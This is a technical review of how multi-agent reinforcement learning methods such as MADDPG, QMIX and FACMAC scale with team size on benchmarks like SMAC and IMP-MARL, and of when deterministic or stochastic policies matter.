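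The quadratic estimate assumes that o and a stay fixed as agents are added, but on SMAC both grow, because a larger battle has more units to observe and more enemies to attack. *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Gogineni, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives quadratic growth for a single critic's input, where Jensen and Goppelsroeder give linear growth. Both are right, because Jensen and Goppelsroeder hold the observation size fixed, while Gogineni and colleagues study a task in which each predator observes all the others. If one critic's input grows quadratically, the total input to n critics grows with the cube of n.

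A team with one shared reward can avoid much of this cost. The 27 observations describe the same battle from 27 viewpoints, and MADDPG's critics may take the state instead, which reduces the input to 1,170 numbers for the state plus 972 for the actions, or 2,142 in total. The team can also train one critic instead of 27. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) trains one global critic for the team reward, shared by all cooperating agents, and a local critic for each agent's individual reward, which takes only that agent's observation and action. With only a team reward, the local critics are unnecessary. A single critic that takes the state would have 2,142 × 64 = 137,088 first-layer weights on this map, less than 1% of the 15 million in the first layers of MADDPG's 27 critics.

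In QMIX, the part that grows is the set of hypernetworks. Say the state has s features, the mixing network has d hidden units, and the hypernetworks have k hidden units. The mixing network needs n × d weights in its first layer, d biases, d weights in its second layer and one final bias. Rashid and colleagues generate the first biases with a single linear layer and everything else with two-layer networks, which gives these weight counts:

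- first-layer weights: sk + knd
- first-layer biases: sd
- second-layer weights: sk + kd
- final bias: sk + k

Leaving out the hypernetworks' own biases, the total is

s(3k + d) + k(nd + d + 1).

For k = 64 and d = 32, this gives 262,080 + 57,408 = 319,488 weights on 27m_vs_30m. The number of agents appears directly only in the smaller term. The larger term grows with s, so the growth of QMIX's mixer depends mostly on how the task's designers describe the state. If s is proportional to n, the hypernetworks grow linearly. SMAC's state contains n last actions of m numbers each, so when enemies increase along with agents, the growth is closer to quadratic.

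QMIX also needs utilities for 27 agents, but one shared network can compute them all, as in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments. Sharing keeps the number of parameters down but doesn't reduce the computation much, because the network must still process 27 histories at every step. FACMAC's critic has the same kind of mixer, and each of its utilities depends on one agent's 321 numbers instead of the team's 8,667.

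A smaller SMAC map, 5m_vs_6m, has the same kind of unit, so comparing against it shows how the numbers change when the team is 5.4 times larger.

| Quantity | 5m_vs_6m | 27m_vs_30m | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per agent | 12 | 36 | 3× |
| Observation features | 55 | 285 | 5.2× |
| State features | 98 | 1,170 | 12× |
| Joint actions | 248,832 | about 10⁴² | about 4 × 10³⁶× |
| Utilities that QMIX compares | 60 | 972 | 16× |
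| Input to one MADDPG critic (all observations and actions) | 335 | 8,667 | 26× |
| First-layer weights in all MADDPG critics (64 units) | 107,200 | 14,976,576 | 140× |
| Weights in QMIX's hypernetworks (k = 64, d = 32) | 34,304 | 319,488 | 9× |

MADDPG's 140-fold increase is close to the cube of 5.4, which is 157. But 15 million weights take up only 60 megabytes at four bytes each, which is little for a modern graphics card. PPO's critics also grow with every unit on the map. A MAPPO critic that takes this state has 1,170 inputs, and an IPPO critic has 285.

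### Storing and fetching experience

One stored step on 27m_vs_30m contains 27 observations, 27 actions, the state and the reward, which total 8,893 numbers if each action is stored as one number. At four bytes per number, a buffer of a million steps takes up about 36 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes on 5m_vs_6m. Fetching the data can be a greater burden than storing it, at least in common implementations of MADDPG.

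Gogineni and colleagues measured how MADDPG and two related algorithms, MATD3 and MASAC, spend their training time on a predator-prey task. The networks had two layers of 64 units, each batch contained 1,024 steps, and the buffer held a million steps. As the team grew from 3 to 48 agents, the share of training time spent updating the networks rose from about 35% to about 90%. The time spent choosing actions grew linearly with the number of agents and was a small share of the total.

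These percentages also give a rough estimate of the growth rate. The ratio of update time to all other time went from 35:65 to 90:10, a 17-fold increase. If the other work grew 16-fold along with the team, the update phase became about 270 times longer, close to the 16² = 256 times expected from quadratic growth. Two more studies by overlapping teams found final shares of 85% and 86%, which by the same calculation imply a 170- to 180-fold increase. The percentages are rounded, but the estimates fit a cost that is quadratic or slightly below.

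Sampling from the replay buffer took 61% of the update phase on average. Calculating the critics' targets took 21%, and computing the losses and gradients for the critics and actors took the remaining 18%.

Sampling dominates for two reasons, the first of which is the number of lookups. Each agent draws its own random batch of K steps, and for every step its critic needs the records of all N agents. That makes N × K lookups per agent and N²K for the team. With K = 1,024, three agents need 9,216 lookups and 48 agents need about 2.4 million.

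Sampling is also slow because the records are scattered in memory. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (Gogineni, Wei and colleagues, 2023) explains that the implementation keeps a separate buffer for each agent and reads it at random positions. Random positions in a large buffer are seldom in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and their neighbors, so the processor keeps waiting for slower memory. Reading short runs of adjacent steps around each random position reduced sampling time by about 27% and, with 12 agents, total training time by 10.2%, without a significant loss of reward. However, the number of lookups still grew quadratically with the number of agents, and each batch contained less varied experience because adjacent steps resemble each other.

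*AccMER* (Gogineni, Mei and colleagues, 2023) studied QMIX and its relatives. In an existing QMIX variant that favors important steps, cache misses rose 2.5-fold when the team grew from 16 to 32 agents, which is somewhat more than linear growth but less than quadratic. Reusing important steps for several updates in a row cut training time by 25.4% compared with that variant at 32 agents. The paper describes computation and memory demands as increasing "exponentially" with the number of agents, but neither the cache-miss measurement nor the N²K count supports exponential growth in the mathematical sense.

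MADDPG may not inherently need this much sampling, because nothing in its loss function requires a different batch for each critic. If all critics used the same K steps, the team would need only NK lookups, as in QMIX, which draws one batch for everyone. The hardware and code also matter. *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wiggins, Meng and colleagues, 2023) profiled MADDPG on a multi-core processor and found that updating the actors and critics took the most time, while passing data between agents took little. The study varied the number of parallel simulations rather than the number of agents, so its result doesn't contradict the quadratic growth, but it suggests that the main bottleneck can change.

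Samvelyan and colleagues report that one QMIX training run on SMAC took between 8 and 16 hours, depending on the map, on a graphics card that was already ordinary in 2019. Their maps had from 2 to 27 agents. QMIX can finish the computation even with 27 agents, so something else makes that map hard.

### How much experience the team needs

An algorithm whose updates take little compute could still need an impractical number of them. Research on this question mostly uses Markov games, where, unlike in Dec-POMDPs, each player may have its own reward and everyone sees the full state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a "curse of multiagents" in these games. The number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts, and most earlier algorithms need an amount of experience that grows at least in proportion to that number.

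With S states and ten agents that each have ten actions, a joint Q table has S × 10¹⁰ entries. If the entries are learned independently, the learner has to try each joint action to estimate its value. A table of the state value V has only S entries, regardless of the number of agents.

V-learning takes advantage of this. Every player runs it separately and needs to know only the state, its own action and its own reward. At each visit to a state, the player does the following:

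1. It draws an action from its current probabilities for that state.
2. It moves its estimate of V toward the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, with a bonus that is larger for states it has seldom visited.
3. It passes the outcome to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns from the results. In the long run, it does nearly as well as the best single option would have done in hindsight. An "adversarial" bandit algorithm keeps this guarantee even if the value of each option keeps changing arbitrarily. This suits a player whose opponents or teammates are also learning, because the algorithm treats their changing behavior as part of the changing values. The player doesn't need to know what the others did and has to try out only its own actions.

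The best earlier guarantee for games with many players, from a centralized algorithm, was on the order of

H⁴S² × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²

episodes, where H is the length of an episode, Aᵢ is player i's number of actions and ε is the permitted error. V-learning needs on the order of

H⁵SA / ε²

episodes, where A is the largest number of actions that any one player has. (Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors.) For ten players with ten actions, the factor for actions falls from ten billion to ten. With the action counts of 27m_vs_30m, it would fall from 10⁴² to 36.

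V-learning's formula is for reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently, and none of them can do better by changing only its own policy. In a correlated equilibrium, the players may base their actions on a shared random signal. For example, two warehouse robots at a crossing could use a virtual traffic light that tells one to go and the other to wait, and neither gains by disobeying after seeing its instruction. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal. For the stricter correlated equilibrium, the formula has A² instead of A, or 1,296 instead of 36.

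V-learning also finds Nash equilibria when there are two players with opposite interests, but not in general games. Finding one in general games is PPAD-complete, which means that no efficient method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. By giving up the joint Q table, V-learning loses the earlier centralized algorithm's guarantee of learning a Nash equilibrium in these games, but that algorithm needed more data and an impractical amount of computation to do so.

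The weaker guarantee can also allow a poor result for a team. In Son and colleagues' 3-by-3 game, neither agent can gain by switching alone if both choose B, so (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium and also satisfies both weaker definitions. V-learning could therefore meet its guarantee at (B, B), where the team receives 0 instead of the 8 it would receive at (A, A).

In some team tasks, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the algorithm. Suppose one joint action on a 27-agent map earned a reward of 1 and all the others earned 0, and the learner had no information about which one it was. Any learner, centralized or not, would have to try about half of the 10⁴² joint actions on average. Practical tasks are learnable because they have more structure. On SMAC, for example, an agent that damages an enemy earns some reward whatever the other 26 agents are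 doing.

The bound also depends on S, the number of states, which usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots that can each stand on any of 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰ arrangements. V-learning removes the product of the action counts from the bound, but not the number of states. Neural networks are meant to deal with both, since they can estimate the value of new states and joint actions from similar ones in their training data. Jin and colleagues' guarantees do not cover neural networks or partial observability. IPPO resembles V-learning in that each agent learns V and probabilities for its own actions, but the proof does not apply to it.

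Exploration shows more directly why QMIX needs more samples as agents are added. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, each agent eventually chose a random action 5% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, a team of five takes 77% of its steps without any agent choosing randomly, but a team of 27 takes only 25% of its steps that way, so most of the larger team's data include at least one agent acting at random.

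Coordinated experiments are also rare. Suppose the team would do better if two particular marines each switched to a particular one of their 36 actions. Each does so by chance once in 720 steps, so both do so together about once in 518,400 steps. Three would switch together about once in 373 million steps. With or without a factored critic, the expected number of steps grows exponentially with the number of agents that must change together, though that number may be only two or three even in a large team.

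### Where "intractable" is accurate

| Method | Work to obtain the next joint action in a target | Numbers that the critics take in per stored step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive joint-action Q-learning | mⁿ scores | State and joint action: s + nm |
| QMIX | nm utilities | n histories, plus the state |
| MADDPG | n actor outputs | n²(o + a) |
| FACMAC | n actor outputs | n(o + a), plus the state |

Naive joint-action Q-learning is literally intractable with many agents. The search is already infeasible with a few dozen, and faster hardware would raise the limit by only a few agents.

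MADDPG's computation grows quadratically with the number of agents if observations stay the same size, and up to cubically if each agent observes all the others. This growth can rule out large teams on a fixed machine, and Gogineni and colleagues use "intractable" in roughly this practical sense. But a shared critic, a shared batch or a more compact input lowers the growth rate without changing the basic method. These changes could not lower it if the joint actions themselves were the obstacle.

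The computation QMIX and FACMAC need grows about as fast as the data that describe the team. When they fail with many agents, the cause is more likely to be a critic that cannot represent the task, exploration that seldom finds the right combination of actions, or a team reward that gives too little information about what each agent contributed.

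## How well do these methods perform with dozens or a hundred agents?

By the counts above, adding agents should slow MADDPG much more than QMIX or FACMAC. But an algorithm can finish its updates on time and still learn nothing useful, so testing the claim of intractability also requires experiments with teams of different sizes. Few of these experiments use large teams. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 120 papers, lists teams of 2 to 27 agents for SMAC and 2 to 11 for simulated football. The largest teams it lists, with up to 2,510 agents, control traffic lights.

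### FACMAC and MADDPG with up to 27 agents

Peng and colleagues compared FACMAC with MADDPG on a predator-prey task in which agents chase faster prey. They trained teams of three, six and nine predators five times each, using different random seeds, and added prey as the team grew. FACMAC earned significantly more reward than MADDPG at every size. With six or nine predators, MADDPG's agents spent most of their time chasing each other.

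Peng and colleagues blame MADDPG's monolithic critic, which receives all the observations as one long input. The critic struggles because it has to learn from examples which few of its many inputs matter to each agent, whereas each utility in FACMAC's critic starts with one agent's observation and action. Computing time can't be the obstacle with only nine agents, since Gogineni and colleagues ran MADDPG with 48.

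A version of FACMAC that simply adds the utilities did even better than standard FACMAC as the number of predators rose. But it did drastically worse on ManyAgent Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. Ten agents each control a short segment of its body, and the robot moves well only if the segments move together. Of the three robot tasks Peng and colleagues tested, this one, run with seven seeds, had the most agents and the largest gap between FACMAC and MADDPG.

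The FACMAC paper also adapts QMIX to continuous actions, under the name COMIX. Each agent samples 64 candidate actions, keeps the six with the highest utility, samples 64 more around those, and repeats the selection. This requires 128 utilities per agent, so computation still grows linearly with the number of agents. COMIX performed about as well as FACMAC on the predator-prey and robot tasks. On these tasks, therefore, how the critic combined the agents' contributions mattered more than whether the agents had separate actors.

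On SMAC, FACMAC did significantly better than MADDPG on four of six maps and about equally well on the other two. The gap was largest on MMM2, which has 10 agents, and 27m_vs_30m, which has 27. FACMAC learned to win consistently on both, while MADDPG learned nothing useful.

The next-largest gap between FACMAC and MADDPG, however, was on 2c_vs_64zg, which has only two agents. They face 64 enemies, so each agent has 70 actions and there are at most 4,900 joint actions. The gap was smaller on bane_vs_bane, where 24 agents with 30 actions each have up to 3 × 10³⁵ joint actions. If monolithic critics failed because of the number of joint actions, the gap would be larger on bane_vs_bane.

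### Separating the critic from the gradient

FACMAC differs from MADDPG in both its factored critic and its centralized gradient, which uses every agent's current action instead of old actions from the buffer. To find out which of the two helps, Peng and colleagues ran an ablation in which each method used the other's gradient.

With the old gradient in both, the factored critic did significantly better than the monolithic critic on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. Factoring therefore helps without the new gradient. The effect of the gradient depended on the critic:

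| Task | Agents | Centralized gradient with a monolithic critic | Centralized gradient with a factored critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | Significantly better | Less variation between seeds |
| MMM2 | 10 | Still nothing useful | Significantly better |
| ManyAgent Swimmer | 2 | No effect | No effect |
| ManyAgent Swimmer | 10 | No gain reported | Significantly better |

The MMM2 results show why the two interact. The centralized gradient takes the critic's slopes at the right joint action, which helps only if the critic has learned the right slopes. Once the critic is good enough, stale actions from the buffer become the main source of error. The two Swimmer rows suggest that this error grows with team size, since old actions did visible harm with nine teammates but not with one.

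These results are strong evidence against MADDPG's critic as published, but weaker evidence against centralized critics in general, because FACMAC's critic is also centralized.

### Maintenance planning with 100 agents

Leroy, Morato and colleagues (2023), in *IMP-MARL*, tested teams of up to 100 agents on maintaining large structures. Each agent looks after one component, in which a crack slowly grows. At every step, the agent can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it. It observes the time and the probability that the crack's size falls in each of several intervals. The team bears the cost of inspections, repairs and the current risk that the whole system fails.

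The benchmark has three kinds of system. The first, a "k-out-of-n" system, fails when too many of its components fail. The second is a version of the first in which the components' initial damage is correlated, so inspecting one component also gives information about the others. The third is an offshore wind farm, where two agents maintain each turbine and a turbine fails if any of its three parts fails. Each system has an optional campaign cost, a fixed charge for any step in which at least one agent inspects or repairs something. This charge rewards agents for working at the same time.

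Leroy and colleagues trained seven methods. QMIX, its relatives QVMix and QPLEX, FACMAC and COMA use centralized training with decentralized execution. The other two were independent Q-learning and a central controller that uses DQN, a standard single-agent Q-learning network. They did not train MADDPG. They ran each method with 10 seeds and 2 million steps per system. For comparison, they searched for the best expert rule in each system, varying how often to inspect and how many components to check each time.

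The central controller is the naive joint-action learner from the previous section. It has one output for each joint action, or 3ⁿ outputs for n agents. That is 243 for five agents, 59,049 for ten and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. Leroy and colleagues ran it only on the smallest systems, with up to five components or two turbines. There, it beat the expert rules but scored below the CTDE methods in most cases, despite having a larger network.

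QMIX kept learning effective policies up to 100 agents, generally with little variation between seeds. FACMAC varied much more, but it achieved some of the best results in the largest systems and in the correlated ones. Independent Q-learning did clearly worse than the CTDE methods in every environment, especially with many agents. Decentralizing the training removed the joint value function, but it did not make learning scale better in this task. (The benchmark did not include PPO, which does much better than independent Q-learning on SMAC.)

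COMA scaled worst of the CTDE methods. This actor-critic method evaluates an agent's action by estimating how the team's value would change if only that agent had acted differently. Leroy and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of computing this comparison for many agents, but 100 agents with three actions each need only 300 such values. Inaccurate estimates are a more likely cause, since one agent out of a hundred changes the team's value only slightly. COMA is also on-policy, so it gets less use out of 2 million steps than methods with a replay buffer.

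### What the comparison with expert rules can tell

Without a campaign cost, the learned policies' advantage over the expert rules was generally smaller with many agents than with few. With a campaign cost, their advantage was limited in smaller systems, where the rules saved a lot of money by automatically grouping inspections, but substantial in the largest. Grouping matters less in a very large system because some component needs work at almost every step, so the team pays the fixed campaign cost anyway.

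Leroy and colleagues cannot tell whether a shrinking advantage means that learning got worse or that the rules got better, because nobody knows the optimal policies for these systems.

For the wind farms, at least, there is good reason to suspect that learning is the problem. Without a campaign cost, each turbine's costs are separate from the others', but all agents receive the same total reward. A team of 100 agents maintains 50 turbines. If the turbines' costs vary independently and by similar amounts, an agent's own turbine accounts for only 2% of the variance in the shared reward. The other 98% is noise for that agent. QMIX's mixing network should help separate each turbine's contribution, but it must learn to do so from the same noisy total.

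Leroy and colleagues also summarize their runs in a way that favors unstable methods. They saved each run's networks every 20,000 steps, tested all 100 versions, and used the best one to represent that seed in the main comparison. A run that learned a good policy and then lost it would still look successful. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants one good maintenance plan, but it shows less about whether training is reliable. FACMAC's variance was high even after this selection, which makes it more worrying than it first appears.

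A hundred agents are also easier to handle here than in a battle, where one agent can block another's path or get it killed. A component's crack grows the same way whatever the other agents do, so the agents affect each other only through the reward and, in the correlated systems, through shared information.

The networks' inputs are also small. In a k-out-of-n system, each observation has 31 numbers, whatever the team size. A monolithic critic for 100 agents would take in 100 × (31 + 3) = 3,400 numbers, compared with 8,667 on 27m_vs_30m. MADDPG could probably have run at this size, but it might not have learned anything.

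### The claim that CTDE stops at a few dozen agents

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) states that CTDE methods are "typically limited to a few dozen agents". The method it proposes runs with 1,000.

The method manages electricity use in a district of buildings with batteries and solar panels. The goal is to minimize each building's energy costs while keeping the average consumption of the whole district below a limit. Each building's policy takes an extra input that works like a price on grid electricity. While the district runs, each building adjusts its price according to its own consumption and averages it with its neighbors' prices. Buildings of the same type share a policy, which PPO trains on a single building with many different prices. Two policies, which took less than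 half an hour to train, served every district from 7 to 1,000 buildings.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that this method's running time grew linearly when they tested it with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. They did not measure any CTDE method at those sizes. They compared their method with MADDPG, MAPPO and two others on energy costs and on keeping to the consumption limit, but did not vary the number of agents. MADDPG exceeded the limit, but it had to work with a fixed price while their method could adjust its price as it went, so the result is not evidence about the effect of team size.

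The limit of a few dozen agents therefore rests on an argument about computation. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues reason that the critics take in the joint state and action, so the computation needed for training must grow at least quadratically with the number of agents. This argument fits MADDPG, which has separate critics, but quadratic growth does not produce a sharp limit. Going from 48 agents to 100 would multiply the computation by about 4.3, which is a large increase but does not make training impossible. The argument does not fit QMIX or FACMAC, whose critics are factored, and Leroy and colleagues trained both with 100 agents.

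Measuring running time would not show a difference either, because the work of choosing actions grows linearly for trained CTDE agents too.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues identify a real disadvantage of CTDE. A critic built for a fixed number of agents needs retraining when that number changes. Their policies don't need retraining because no building's actions affect another building's state, so one building can learn alone. They state that their method does not cover tasks such as several robots moving through a shared workspace, which excludes the warehouse.

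The StarCraft simulator is not limited to 27 agents. *Learning to attend and reorder* (2026) introduced SAMPO, a method that uses attention to weigh information about other units, and tested it on SMAC environments with up to hundreds of agents.

### One map, two verdicts on QMIX

Studies have reported conflicting results for QMIX even at the same team size. On bane_vs_bane, Peng and colleagues found that QMIX struggled to find the optimal policy within 2 million steps. Yu and colleagues trained it until it converged or reached 10 million steps, and it won a median of 100% of its test battles across six seeds, with a standard deviation of zero.

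Training time probably explains much of the difference in results, but the studies differed in other ways too. Yu and colleagues wrote their own version of QMIX and searched for good settings, such as the learning rate and the network's architecture. The version of StarCraft may also matter. Peng and colleagues used a newer one than earlier SMAC papers and warn that results are not always comparable between versions.

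In Peng and colleagues' experiments, FACMAC won 100% of its battles on this map within the same 2 million steps, using the same kind of monotonic mixing as QMIX. The task was therefore learnable with 24 agents and this form of critic. They credit FACMAC's faster progress to policy gradients. QMIX's trouble in the short run was slow learning, which is easy to mistake for a limit on team size.

Results on this map can also depend heavily on the random seed. Yu and colleagues list a median win rate of 100% for RODE, a method that divides agents into roles, but the standard deviation is 46.4 percentage points. Some runs must have had much lower win rates, and a study with only a few seeds might have reported a very different median.

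### Difficulty and tuning

Maps of different sizes are also hard to compare because they differ in more than the number of agents. Geng and colleagues argue that, for benchmarks in general, difficulty depends on factors such as how much the agents rely on each other, and that some tasks with few agents are harder to scale than tasks with many.

QMIX's performance also depends on tuning. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hu, Harding and colleagues ran QMIX before and after adjusting its settings for each map. The table lists their median win rates beside those of Yu and colleagues, who trained for up to 10 million steps.

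| Map | Agents | QMIX in Yu and colleagues' study | QMIX before Hu and colleagues' tuning | QMIX after their tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 75.8% | 84% | 90% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 9.4% | 0% | 93% |
| corridor | 6 | 84.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 82.8% | 3% | 93% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25m | 25 | 85.9% | not listed | not listed |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 39.1% | 56% | 100% |

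QMIX's worst results before tuning came from maps with six or eight agents. Among the large maps, its win rate in Yu and colleagues' study fell from 85.9% on 25m to 39.1% on 27m_vs_30m. The two extra marines can hardly explain that drop, because the sides are equal on 25m, while on 27m_vs_30m the team is outnumbered by three and has to fight more skillfully to win.

After Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX, it won every test battle on 27m_vs_30m. Their changes included a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and a longer period of exploration. On 6h_vs_8z, extending exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 percentage points, but extending it to a million made learning collapse. They also found that a buffer of 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than one of 20,000, partly because old data goes out of date faster when many agents are learning.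 They did not isolate which change made the difference with 27 agents.

With separate tuning for each map, QMIX may do better than a user should expect at the first attempt. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which they tuned several algorithms with the same search over settings. QMIX again won 100% of games on 27m_vs_30m, and so did VDN, which only adds the agents' utilities. LICA, an actor-critic method whose mixing critic has no monotonicity constraint, won 9%, so a more flexible critic was no advantage for this large team.

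QMIX does worse on some other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that QMIX and QPLEX tended to settle on worse policies as the number of agents grew, and fell significantly behind actor-critic methods. Its examples include Spread, where agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and Pressure Plate, where some agents stand on plates to hold doors open for others. Both tasks require several agents to be in the right places at once, which random exploration seldom achieves with a large team. QMIX failed completely in the robot warehouse, but earned the highest rewards in a group of tasks with high-dimensional observations. In the tasks where it declined with team size, QMIX could still complete its computations but learned poor policies.

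### Shared networks change what a larger team means

Nearly all of these results come from teams that share one agent network. Leroy and colleagues point out that each episode then provides one training sequence per agent. In 2 million steps, a team of three produces 6 million experiences, and a team of 100 produces 200 million. Experiences from the same episode overlap, but the larger team still has far more data for training its network.

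Yu and colleagues also share networks between interchangeable agents, and the published FACMAC uses one actor network for the whole team. Sharing probably helps to explain why any method could train 100 agents in 2 million steps, because with a separate network for each agent, every network would get only 2 million experiences, however large the team. Peng and colleagues describe the critic as the only difference between MADDPG and FACMAC with the old gradient, so their MADDPG presumably shared its actor too, and sharing doesn't explain why FACMAC beat it.

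## Are the learned policies deterministic, and when does that matter?

The other common complaint about QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC is that their policies are deterministic and so cannot play mixed strategies. This complaint is unrelated to team size. The policies may or may not be deterministic, depending on the algorithm and the type of action. Whether determinism reduces reward depends on the task, and it mostly doesn't in the cooperative benchmarks described so far.

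### What the trained agents do

During training, a QMIX agent takes a random action with probability ε and its highest-utility action otherwise. In their 2018 experiments, Rashid and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. They turned off this randomness for tests, so the tested policies were deterministic.

Leaving ε-greedy exploration on would not have produced a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses the probability of each action to suit the game. With ε = 0.05, a warehouse robot with five actions takes its highest-valued action 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time. Learning can change which action has the highest value, but not these percentages.

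MADDPG's deterministic actors for continuous actions were a design choice. Lowe and colleagues first write down an update for stochastic policies that uses the same kind of critic:

∇J = average of ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

where πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after observing oᵢ. The update makes an action more probable the higher the critic scores it. Only then do they move on to deterministic actors, which they found to work very well in practice. A critic that scores joint actions is therefore compatible with either kind of policy.

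With discrete actions, MADDPG and FACMAC can use Gumbel-Softmax, in which case their actors output a probability for each action. Peng and colleagues sample FACMAC's discrete actions from these probabilities during training. After training, a user can keep sampling or always take the most probable action, as with PPO.

| Method | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Deterministic | Needs an extension such as COMIX |
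| MADDPG and FACMAC | Stochastic if the user keeps drawing | Deterministic |
| IPPO and MAPPO | Stochastic if the user keeps drawing | Stochastic if the user keeps drawing |

The complaint that the learned policies are deterministic is therefore right about QMIX, but it applies to MADDPG and FACMAC only when actions are continuous. An agent that can randomize may still not do so. If the critic keeps scoring one action above the rest in some situation, any actor-critic method will shift more and more probability to that action.

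### A team with one reward needs no randomness

Every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Amato states this result and cites his 2016 book with Frans Oliehoek for it. The argument is short for tasks with a finite number of steps.

Suppose robots A and B follow stochastic policies and remember their whole histories. A's history gets longer at every step, so A never faces the same history twice in one episode. A could therefore make all its random draws before the episode starts, one for each history it might face, and then follow the resulting list. The team's expected return would be the same. But a list with one action for each history is a deterministic policy, so A's stochastic policy amounts to picking a deterministic policy at random. The team's return J is then a weighted average,

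J(π_A, π_B) = Σ P(d) × J(d, π_B),

where the sum runs over A's deterministic policies d, and P(d) is the probability that A's draws produce d.

With B's policy held fixed, the return is linear in these probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so A has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as its stochastic one. A can switch to that policy, and B can then switch in the same way while A's new policy stays fixed. Both policies are now deterministic, and the return has not fallen. This works from any starting point, so no stochastic team can beat the best deterministic team.

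The switches have to happen one at a time because the return is linear in each policy separately, but not in both together. Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one of the two robots enters a crossing, and 0 otherwise. If A enters with probability p and B with probability q, the expected reward is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

When both robots decide by coin toss, the expected reward is 0.5. If B keeps tossing its coin (q = 0.5), A does equally well whatever it chooses, so it can always enter. B's best reply is then always to wait, which raises the reward to 1.

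When the two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, a fixed rule that A goes first works better than random choices because it settles the order immediately. The robots need randomness only if something forces both to follow the same rule, such as a shared network that doesn't receive each robot's ID as input.

On SMAC, the enemy units follow a built-in script and do not adapt to the learning team, so the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP with the enemies as part of the environment. QMIX's inability to play mixed strategies therefore cannot explain its losses there, as long as its agents remember enough of what they have observed. Leroy and colleagues' maintenance tasks also have no adaptive opponent, since the team only has to deal with a growing crack.

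The theorem describes the best policy, not how to find it, so random actions are still useful for exploration, and policy-gradient methods for discrete actions still need probabilities that they can adjust gradually. The type of policy also makes a small practical difference to memory. Amato notes that an agent with a deterministic policy can record only its observations, whereas one with a stochastic policy may also need to record its actions. This is because an agent can work out its past actions from its observations if its policy is deterministic, but it cannot reconstruct random draws.

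### Agents without memory

The argument fails if agents have no memory. A memoryless agent bases each action only on its current observation, and the same observation can recur many times in an episode. Drawing one action per observation in advance would make the agent repeat that action whenever the observation recurs, while drawing a new action each time lets it vary.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a single-agent task in which it matters whether the policy is deterministic. The task has two states, which look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while A gives −R and leaves it in place. In the second state, A gives R and moves the agent back to the first, while B gives −R and leaves it in place.

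An agent that always takes the same action may earn R once, but it then gets stuck in the state where that action is wrong and loses R at every later step. An agent that chooses A or B with equal probability at each step earns an average reward of zero. An agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake, at the start, and earns R from then on. The totals below are for R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

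| Policy | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −10 or −8, depending on the starting state |
| A coin toss at every step | 0 |
| Alternating, which requires memory | 8 or 10, depending on the first action |
| The right action every time, which requires seeing the state | 10 |

All of these gaps grow without limit as R increases. Randomizing does much better than always taking the same action here, but the alternating policy, which uses memory and is deterministic, does better still.

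Determinism matters for MADDPG because the actors in the original experiments had no memory. If a memoryless robot with a deterministic policy pushes against an obstacle and its observation doesn't change, it will push forever. A stochastic policy would eventually free it. A recurrent actor is a better remedy, because its memory can record that the last three pushes failed. QMIX's agents on SMAC are already recurrent.

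### Opponents that can exploit a fixed choice

Randomness is useful in itself when someone is trying to predict an agent's action. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always chooses rock scores −1 in every round against an opponent who always chooses paper, and any other fixed choice does equally badly against the move that beats it.

Suppose instead that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. An opponent who knows these probabilities can expect to earn

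- r − s by playing paper,
- p − r by playing scissors,
- s − p by playing rock.

These three amounts add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent will choose the corresponding action. They are all zero only if r = p = s = 1/3, so uniform play is the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each would lose 0.25 a round to paper. An agent whose greedy action is rock and which explores with ε = 0.05 would lose 0.95, only slightly less than the 1 it would lose by always playing rock.

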